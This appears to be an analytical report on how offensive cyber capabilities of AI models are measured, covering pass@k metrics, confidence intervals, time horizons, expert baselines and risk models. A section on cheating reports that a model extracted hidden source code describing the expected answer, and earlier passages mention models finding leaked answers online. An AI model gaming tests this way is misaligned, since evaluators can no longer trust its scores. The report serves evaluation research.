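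A model may also reach the goal in a way the evaluator didn't intend, such as finding the answer online. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected two scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after finding such cases. For a single agent, it marked three solutions as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it blocked the leaked answers and repeated 11 problems, and the agents still solved 8 of them. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the team's score by about 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.24. Repeating the problems is fairer, because a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to solve the problem without it.

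Any help given during the run counts as part of the starting information. Erdem's program prompted a model to move on when the model repeated itself or stayed too long at one stage. The measured success rates include the effect of these prompts, so an attacker without a similar program might do worse.

Each run should also start from the same state. A scanning tool in Erdem's test stored its results, so 398 of the 400 runs could reuse results from an earlier run. Erdem estimates that this saved only 5 to 30 seconds per run. In a different test, leftover files could reveal the solution.

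Published test conditions are sometimes wrong. Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which had listed a limit of 1 million tokens for a test with an unlimited budget. Evaluators should also publish the test conditions next to the threat scenario, so that readers can see where they differ.

### How a higher limit raises the score

A model can try several ideas within one run, and more if the turn limit is higher. Suppose each idea takes five turns and has an independent 10% chance of working. A run of 25 turns has room for five ideas and succeeds 41% of the time. A run of 50 turns has room for ten and succeeds 65% of the time. Both figures are pass@1 for the same model.

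An evaluator could instead count each idea as a separate attempt and report a pass@1 of 10%. All three figures would be correct, but an assessor who put 65% into a formula for a live network would assume that defenders overlook up to nine failed ideas. A report should therefore state both the limit and how many failed actions a typical successful run contained.

In Erdem's test, GPT-4o-mini reached the limit in 72 of its 100 runs. It had already exploited all three services in 49 of those runs but not in the other 23. Its measured success rate was 56%. With no limit, the rate could have been from 56% to 79%, depending on how many of the 23 runs would have succeeded. Wei and colleagues varied the limit directly, from 10 to 30 rounds of commands. Success rates rose significantly on three collections of capture-the-flag tasks, though each increase in the limit helped less than the one before.

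### Challenges solved and runs that succeeded

Rodriguez and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of 50 challenges (24%) and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs (16%). A challenge counted as solved if any run succeeded, so the 24% is closer to pass@k, with k averaging about 25 runs per challenge. The 16% is an average over single attempts.

A count of solved challenges depends partly on luck. The model solved one of the challenges in only 5% of attempts. In a repeat test with 25 attempts, it would have about a 28% chance of failing every time, which would lower the count by one. The count also depends on the number of attempts. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes tests with between 10 and 50 attempts per challenge, depending on the collection. If one success is enough, a challenge with a 5% success rate per attempt has a 40% chance of counting as solved after 10 attempts and a 92% chance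 after 50.

An average over runs also has a problem, because it gives more weight to challenges with more runs. Rodriguez and colleagues list success rates for nine challenges, ranging from 5% to 66%. Even if the model also solved the two trivial warm-up challenges every time, the average over all 50 would be just under 10%, well below the reported 16%. Either the solved challenges had more runs than the others, or the figures come from different sets of results. The second explanation has some support, since the paper gives two counts of solved challenges, 12 and 11, and the list matches the 11.

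### Which k evaluators report

Wei and colleagues collected the values of k used in well-known evaluations. The last column of the table shows the score a model would get if it had a 5% chance of success on each attempt at every task.

| Evaluation | k | Score at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 3 | 14% |
| NYU CTF | 5 | 23% |
| British and American government institutes, on OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 40% |
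| OpenAI, on o3 and o4-mini | 12 | 46% |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 79% |

The same model could therefore score anywhere from 14% to 79%. These evaluations date from 2025 or earlier, but k still varies, even within a single model's card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex uses both pass@12 and pass@1.

A model can have a high pass@12 even if it fails nearly every attempt. OpenAI calculated pass@12 for o3 and o4-mini from 16 runs per task. Under the usual estimator for pass@k, a task with one success in 16 runs has a pass@12 of 75% but a pass@1 of only 6%. With two successes, its pass@12 rises to 95%.

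Anthropic now reports pass@1 for Cybench. According to *Section 3*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the scores were 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had reported pass@30 instead, all four might have scored close to 100%. A pass@1 score can be an average over several attempts per task. Anthropic averaged 10 attempts per challenge for Claude Mythos Preview and 30 for the earlier models.

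The scores cover only 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges because Anthropic's infrastructure couldn't run the other five. Kassianik and colleagues used 39, so two Cybench scores may come from different sets of tasks as well as different limits.

Recording only whether a model ever succeeded can hide a large improvement. Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card* cites a test in which Anthropic's models each had 250 trials at turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 trials (8.8%) and Claude Opus 5 in 131 (52.4%). Both models would get the same result on a yes-or-no measure, although Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 11 trials per success and Claude Opus 5 about two.

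Evaluators could avoid choosing between pass@1 and pass@k by publishing the number of runs and successes for every task. Readers could then calculate either metric, for any k up to the number of runs.

### How much a few runs can show

A success rate from ten runs is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval, a common type of 95% confidence interval for success rates, shows how rough. It contains every value of p for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation. For an observed rate r in n runs, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

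(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Observed rate | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–28% | 0–11% | 0–3.7% |
| 30% | 11–60% | 17–48% | 22–40% |
| 60% | 31–83% | 42–75% | 50–69% |

A simpler textbook formula, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0% when no run succeeds, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. The Wilson formula avoids this problem.

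Ten runs are rarely enough to compare two models. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in ten runs each, a gap at least as large as three against six would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as success rates of 75% and 35%, about 80% of the time. For moderate differences, Erdem recommends closer to 100 runs.

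Evaluators can also spread their runs over many tasks. On its easier tasks, AISI averaged ten runs for older models and five for models from GPT-5 onwards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results on expert-level tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages match a whole number of successes out of 105 attempts, which could be five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI tested them this way, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Claude Mythos Preview 72 times, a difference too small to show that GPT-5.5 is better.

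Repeating the same tasks also can't show how a model would do on other tasks. Suppose a model always solves 15 of the 21 tasks and never solves the other six. Its score will be 71.4% however often the evaluator repeats the test. But if the tasks are a random sample of expert-level work, 15 successes out of 21 give an interval of about 50% to 86% for the model's success rate on such work in general. The evaluator would need to test the model on more tasks to narrow that interval.

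### When no run succeeds

If a model fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%. (The Wilson interval extends to 3.7% because it allows for error in both directions.) At $10 per attempt, roughly what AISI's longer attempts cost, a 3% success rate means about $333 per success, which many attackers could afford.

The number of failed runs an evaluator needs depends on how many attempts the attacker has. An attacker with a large number of attempts, k, has a 90% chance of success if p is about 2.3/k. Ruling out a p that high with 95% confidence takes about 1.3 times k failed runs. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that means about 1,300 failed runs, or $13,000 at $10 each. An evaluator could afford this for one important task but would struggle to afford it for a hundred.

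### 400 runs against one target

Confidence intervals cover only chance variation between attempts, not faults that affect many attempts at once, like the one that changed the ranking in Erdem's study.

The target had three deliberately weak services: a web shop, a remote login and a file server. In March 2026, each of the four models attacked it 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small model run locally, in 25. The confidence intervals for Gemini (77–91%) and Claude (51–70%) don't overlap, so Gemini seems clearly more reliable.

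But Anthropic's overloaded service rejected 91 of Claude's 1,135 requests, and Erdem's program recorded each rejection as a refusal by the model instead of resending the request. From the third turn onwards, a single rejection ended the run. Rejections occurred in 42 runs, of which 39 ended early without full success and three succeeded. Claude succeeded in all 58 of the other runs.

Claude's success rate in those 58 runs alone is 100%, with an interval of 94–100%, which puts it ahead of Gemini. This may be slightly too favourable, because longer runs make more requests and are more likely to meet an error, so the 58 may exclude some slow runs that would have failed anyway. However, the errors depended mainly on when a run took place, so 100% is probably much closer than 61% to Claude's real success rate on this target.

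Erdem argues that the errors make the estimate less certain but don't bias it, because they were unrelated to the model's behaviour. That would be true if the estimate excluded the affected runs, but the 61% figure counts them as failures. An earlier draft wrongly described the errors as safety refusals, which would have credited Claude with a safeguard that never operated. The program deleted and repeated runs in which the service failed completely, but kept runs with partial failures in the results. Evaluators should decide before the test which technical failures justify a repeat, and report how many occurred.

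Erdem intended to run all the models at a temperature of 0.3, but the program didn't send the setting to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. This probably made Claude's behaviour more varied, so Erdem doesn't compare its variety with that of the other models.

Erdem's assumption that temperature doesn't bias success rates in either direction is doubtful, because Seah and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced one model's average score by 39%. But a lower temperature couldn't have improved on 58 successes in 58 runs, so temperature can't explain why Claude scored below Gemini. It does make the comparison less exact, and so does the fact that the three commercial models had access to only about the last five exchanges of a run, while the local model had access to all of them.

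All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The target was also deliberately easy. The percentages therefore don't show what current models can do, but the same errors could distort a test of any model that runs on a provider's service.

### Partial credit

Erdem's main measure gives no credit for exploiting two services out of three. The table adds two other ways to score the same runs.

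| Model | All three services | Average share of services | At least one service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 83% | 100% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25% | 55% | 79% |

Each measure produces a different ranking. GPT-4o-mini is third if only complete success counts, second on the average share and first if one service is enough. Claude drops from second place to last, but mainly because the service errors ended most of the affected runs before it had exploited anything.

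The right measure depends on what the attacker needs. Someone looking for any way into a network may need only one weak service, so the last column is the relevant one. The first column is relevant when an attack works only if every part succeeds. The average share fits neither case. A model could score 50% by always getting halfway, or by completing half its runs and failing the rest immediately, and these two models would pose very different levels of danger.

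Partial credit is most useful when complete success is rare. If two models both score 0% on a long attack, the number of steps each completed can still show which is closer to finishing, as in AISI's tests on "The Last Ones". But if a step near the end is hard, a model can earn many of the points and still have little chance of finishing, so evaluators who award partial credit should also publish the rate of complete success.

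### Strengths and limits of an objective rate

Another evaluator who tests the same model on the same tasks with the same limits should get the same success rate, apart from chance variation. The rate is also a probability, so an assessor can use it directly in the formulas for repeated attempts, cost per success or detection. An assessor can't do this with a statement that a model performs "like a junior specialist" until someone has measured how often junior specialists succeed.

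The main weakness is that the rate depends on which tasks the evaluator chose. Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both trivial challenges, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of 12 hard ones. If the collection had contained 28 easy and 8 medium challenges, it would have solved about 48% of the total instead of 24%.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting vulnerabilities but hardly better at avoiding detection, so the improvement in its overall average success rate would depend on how many tasks of each kind the average included.

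Tasks that are much too easy or too hard reveal little about progress. *Gemini 2.5* describes two collections of tasks that had become so easy that scores hardly changed between model generations, and another that was still too hard to show a difference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, although Claude Mythos Preview got considerably further on "The Last Ones".

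A success rate alone doesn't show how difficult the tasks were, so evaluators often add labels such as "easy" and "hard", but these labels reflect what people find difficult. Rodriguez and colleagues based theirs on expert judgement and comparison with public tasks. Yet the model they tested had its highest listed success rate, 66%, on a challenge labelled medium, while its rates on the four listed easy challenges were between 40% and 50%.

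## Measuring performance against human experts

Evaluators can measure how people perform on a task and compare the model with them, instead of guessing how difficult the task is. A claim such as "expert level" can come from at least five different comparisons, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates on the same task under equal conditions | Whether the model or the expert is more likely to succeed | How either would do on other tasks |
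| Rank in a live competition | How the model compares with many motivated people on new tasks | How likely a single attempt is to succeed |
| Human time a task takes | How long a task the model can handle at a stated success rate | How much retries would help |
| Expert judgement of the output | Qualities that an automatic check misses | A probability of success |
| Controlled trial of people with and without the model | How much the model helps people of a given skill | What the model can do alone |

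### Competitions and a live network

Competitions provide many human results at little cost to the evaluator. In March 2025, two teams entered four AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, an annual hacking contest. The best agent finished in roughly 800th place. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) places it in the top 10% of the 8,129 human teams that registered, but only in the top 21% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge.

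A higher success rate also does not guarantee a higher rank. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an agent from Alias Robotics that captured 19 of 20 flags (95%) at one contest but finished 21st of 163 teams, presumably because other teams got all 20 or were faster. At another contest, it won the top prize with 41 of 45 (91%). The paper argues that good agents have effectively solved this kind of contest. Alias Robotics has an interest in that claim, but RAND also suspects that capture-the-flag tests are close to saturation.

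*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on the same new challenges that human teams faced in a live contest. The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams, and cost $96.32. But choosing the best of 12 after seeing the scores is a little like having 12 attempts, so an attacker who had to choose in advance might do worse. The researchers found that agents struggled with some tasks that required constant interaction with the target, though people found these tasks manageable.

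Finding flaws in a live network is closer to professional work. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and seven AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. One agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid, which is consistent with 11 reports in total. Existing agents such as Codex did worse than most of the professionals, so how AI compared with professionals depended on the agent tested.

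Finishing second among eleven is good evidence that ARTEMIS could compete with professionals, but not that it was better than most of them. If the researchers had added an eleventh professional of the same general standard instead of ARTEMIS, that person would have had an 18% chance of finishing in the top two. A count of vulnerabilities also does not give the probability that an attack on a chosen machine would succeed.

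### How a time horizon works

A time horizon uses human working time as a scale of difficulty. In the method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, an average on which one very slow person has less effect. The model then makes several attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time, t:

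success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

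A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would help mainly with the mixed third, so an attacker with ten attempts might complete about two-thirds of such tasks, whereas the formula for a single task gives 99.9% at p = 50%.

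### The gap between 50% and 80%

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two values imply a β of about 0.58, which can be used in the formula to calculate the horizon at other success rates.

| Success rate required | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 52 hours (calculated) |
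| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | About 7 seconds (calculated) |

The calculated values illustrate the curve and are not measurements. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, the table shows why an assessor has to choose a success rate before reading off a horizon. For example, an attacker with a single attempt may want more reliability than even the 80% horizon offers.

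The choice of success rate can also change how fast progress appears. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a LessWrong forum discussion, points out that the leading models' 80% horizon had stayed between 27 and 32 minutes since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while their 50% horizon rose. But that covers only a short period, and METR finds similar long-term trends at both levels.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the curve too shallow. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered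 recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Horizons from different sets of tasks are therefore hard to compare. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, each changed somewhat.

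### Horizons for cyber tasks

The AI Security Institute calculates 80% horizons from its own short cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate.

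The institute's estimate of 4.7 months changes little when any single model is left out, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, the institute said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. In December, after two newer models had solved its hardest range, it saw no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The 4.7-month estimate may therefore be too slow for late 2026.

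A better estimate would need longer tasks. Only six tasks in the set take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt and solved the sixth when it had no token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a horizon. The institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.

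Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was four times as long on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. The two tests also had different budgets, so the difference doesn't reflect skill alone.

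Lyptus allowed 2 million tokens per task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the research, says that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with 10 million tokens increased its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Those tasks got a second attempt as well as a bigger budget, so some of the increase may come from the retry.

### When a model cheats

A horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

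| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row.

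For a cyber assessment, neither extreme is obviously right. An attacker doesn't mind if a model breaks the rules of a task, and finding a hidden file is a useful skill. But a real target has no hidden answer written for an evaluator, so a success that depended on one is weak evidence that the model could carry out the attack. Evaluators would need to check which cheating attempts would have an equivalent on a real system.

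### Experts as estimators and judges

Experts can also provide a baseline without attempting the test. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate how much work it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware attack and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They had to assume that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. Each expert estimated the working days and direct expenses for each phase of two attacks. Seven attacks had two estimates, and the other six had one, which a second expert reviewed.

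The researchers converted working days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources. Preparing the attack tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and cost an average of $206,700 in those nine, or about five months of one expert's salary. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and cost an average of $44,800. The final phase, in which attackers carry out their aim, cost an average of $525,000 in five attacks, but $16,500 if SolarWinds is excluded.

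These baselines suggest where AI could save attackers the most work, but they can't show whether Gemini 2.0 Flash was better or worse than an expert, because the experts estimated how much work historical attacks took, while the model attempted 50 separate challenges. Evaluators would have to show that solving the challenges predicts how many days a model would save attackers.

Experts can also judge what the model produced. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. An experienced reviewer could notice when an exploit that passes its test would be too slow or conspicuous to use in an attack.

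Experts can also notice strengths that a pass mark doesn't measure. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the "Zero Energy" range, the AI Security Institute's staff concluded from the models' work that the models had done original security research. Help Net Security reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The staff had seen nothing like this on earlier ranges. Their judgement is good evidence of a new kind of behaviour, but an assessor can't use it to calculate a success rate for another network.

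### People with and without the model

A controlled trial measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance from using a model. The AI Security Institute commissioned one from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three multi-stage simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

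On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

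The models may still have helped, because a trial of this size can miss an effect that would matter a great deal to defenders. Suppose the 157 people formed four equal groups of about 39, and novices completed the easiest attack 30% of the time without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement would still include zero, running from about −3 to +39 percentage points.

The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI received refusals, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore tested the models with the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. An attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

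RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human participants had been allowed eight hours. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. Its operators used no real cyber knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck. RAND concludes that anyone who can install the software can now carry out attacks that were out of reach for most people in 2025.

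The second study doesn't overturn the first, because it used newer models and used them differently. In the trial, people asked a chatbot for advice and did the work themselves, while in the later test an agent did the work. RAND doesn't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of letting them act. But the two studies show how quickly an uplift trial can go out of date. When RAND published the trial in May 2026, the models that solved all its challenges had already been in use for at least a month.

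### Who counts as an expert

"Expert" can refer to very different people. METR's human testers average about five years of relevant experience, and those who did cybersecurity tasks have less than those who did software tasks. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* based one of its time horizons on the top 1% of human teams at Cyber Apocalypse. Better experts finish a task sooner, so the same model gets a shorter time horizon when evaluators compare it with a better group.

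*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) revisits a June 2025 estimate that gave the best models a 50% cyber horizon of only six minutes, based on one attempt per task. Many of the human times behind that figure were estimates that used Cybench as a reference, and Cybench lists how long the first team took to solve each challenge. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters agreed that relying on first-solve times could explain much of the gap between his result and METR's longer horizons for software work.

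The fastest team's time also depends on how many teams tried. If 400 teams each have a 1% chance of solving a challenge, there is a 98% chance that at least one will solve it. The organisers can then list a human solving time, even though a typical team would almost certainly fail. Comparing a model's pass@1 with that result means comparing one attempt by the model with hundreds by people.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast* sets an even higher standard. It defines an AI's "hacking horizon" as the time a top professional team of five would need for tasks that the AI solves 50% of the time. But the forecast allows the AI up to ten attempts with feedback, as long as it costs no more than the humans. With ten independent attempts at a single task, a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt would be enough to reach 50%.

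### Few people, and noisy times

Human performance varies so much that a baseline from a handful of people can be misleading. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one main participant, a novice who used an AI agent. The novice took seven hours on one challenge, compared with an average of three for beginners, partly because the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly. On another challenge, beginners' times averaged 5.1 hours with a standard deviation of 6.9 hours, so a single person's time could be far from the average.

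METR found that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The factor is four for times that researchers estimated without a successful human run. A task estimated at four hours could therefore easily take one hour or 16. This noise tends to make 80% horizons too short. It also tends to make the best models' 50% horizons too long, because the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many overestimates.

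Comparing success rates directly requires even more people when success is rare. If experts succeed 2% of the time and a model 5% of the time, an evaluator needs about 590 attempts by experts and 590 by the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experts learn from their first attempt, so each attempt would need a different expert. At eight hours each and $60 an hour, 590 experts would cost about $280,000 for one task.

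### Human failures and unequal budgets

Experts also fail, but a time horizon mostly doesn't reflect their failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, explains that task lengths come only from successful human runs. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of human runs succeed. Some people fail because they lack the right expertise, and others give up, perhaps from boredom.

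Suppose one expert finishes a task in four hours and another gives up after eight. METR counts the task as four hours long, but the experts spent 12 hours for one success. The 12-hour figure is the human equivalent of a model's expected cost per success, and using it would make the model look better by comparison. METR accepts that leaving out failures makes long tasks look too short and so underestimates models. But its testers knew less about each task than people who do such work every day, which makes the times too long. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

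A fair comparison also has to give both sides similar resources. In the university test, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. An attacker could run such a version for more than three hours for the price of one professional's hour, so comparing results over equal hours would understate what the agent could do for the same money.

The AI Security Institute's cyber horizons involve a much larger imbalance. The institute estimates that 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so its limit of 2.5 million tokens costs about $2, which would pay for two minutes of a professional's time at $60 an hour. An expert may work for up to 12 hours on the same task. The institute chose the limit to keep results comparable over time and acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do.

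With a larger budget in "Zero Energy", GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, about the price of 2.8 hours of a professional's work, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $429, or about seven hours. The AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. A person seems very unlikely to finish it in under three hours, but there is no human baseline to show how much less the models cost than an expert.

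### When the two measures disagree

Even a perfect comparison with experts doesn't show how likely a model's attack is to work. Suppose experts succeed at a very hard task 2% of the time and a model succeeds 5% of the time. The model is two and a half times as likely to succeed as the experts, but it still fails 19 times out of 20. On an easier task, experts might succeed 99% of the time and a model 90% of the time. The model fails ten times as often as the experts, but it usually succeeds.

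| Success rate per attempt | One success in ten attempts | Ten different tasks in a row, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 5% | 40% | Practically 0% |
| Expert, 2% | 18% | Practically 0% |
| Model, 90% | Practically 100% | 35% |
| Expert, 99% | Practically 100% | 90% |

The table assumes independent attempts and, in the last column, equally difficult tasks. A rule that treated only models above expert level as dangerous would flag the 5% model and ignore the 90% one, even though the 90% model would be more useful to an attacker with one attempt at a monitored network. If the attacker can retry ten times, the difference between 90% and 99% becomes negligible, but it matters again if ten tasks have to succeed in sequence.

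To estimate whether an attack would succeed, an assessor therefore needs the objective success rate, whether the attacker is working privately on a copy of a program or has only one chance to attack infrastructure. A time horizon can help fill gaps when nobody has tested the exact task, provided that the success rate used to define the horizon fits the scenario.

Comparison with experts is most useful for estimating what would change if an attacker had the model. A state-backed group whose staff already succeed 99% of the time gains no reliability from a model that succeeds 90% of the time, though it may save money or attack more targets. A criminal who can't hire such people might go from almost no chance of success to 90%. Comparing the model with the attackers who would use it is therefore more relevant for small companies that have so far been safe because skilled attackers had better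 targets. For these companies, an expert baseline matters mainly because it shows how scarce the skill was before the model existed.

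## From measured performance to risk estimates and thresholds

Success rates and comparisons with experts measure a model's performance. The harm it could do also depends on how many attackers use it, how many targets they have and how much damage each success causes.

### One model in two scenarios

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $40. A criminal uses it once against each of 1,000 similar small companies. The campaign costs $40,000 and produces 50 successes on average, or one per $800.

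A spy uses the same model against one particular company, where each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign. Under the campaign formula, the spy has about a 9.5% chance of success and makes 1.9 attempts on average, for an average total cost of $76. Dividing $76 by 9.5% gives $800 per success, the same as for the criminal. But the criminal can get more successes by spending more to attack other companies, while spending more doesn't improve the spy's chance against this one.

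| | 5% success, $40 per attempt | 5% success, $4 per attempt | 50% success, $40 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal: expected successes | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Criminal: cost per success | $800 | $80 | $80 |
| Spy: chance of success | 9.5% | 9.5% | 67% |

A tenfold price cut greatly helps the criminal, who can now get the same 50 successes for $4,000. It saves the spy some money but doesn't improve the spy's chance of success. Raising the success rate to 50% helps both attackers. An assessor who tracked only the cost per success would see no difference between the two improvements.

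The comparison also depends on how much damage each break-in does. With the original model, the spy's campaign has the higher expected damage only if breaking into that one company does more than 525 times as much damage as breaking into a small company.

### Multiplying attackers, attacks, success and damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine these quantities in a single estimate:

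expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per success

One "attack" here can involve many attempts by a model, such as hundreds of private tries at writing an exploit that the attacker then uses once.

Suppose 100 attackers each launch 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year. If AI increases the number of attackers to 150 and doubles both the number of attacks per attacker and the success rate, the expected damage rises sixfold to $30 million, though no single factor has more than doubled.

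The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors, and the attack itself into steps.
3. Estimate the damage without AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, in this case scores on two benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different levels of ability.
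6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The nine scenarios use a scale of operational capacity (OC) from amateurs to the most capable states.

| Attacker level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased login details; stealing login details to sell |
| OC3 | Overloading a service with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
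| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage |

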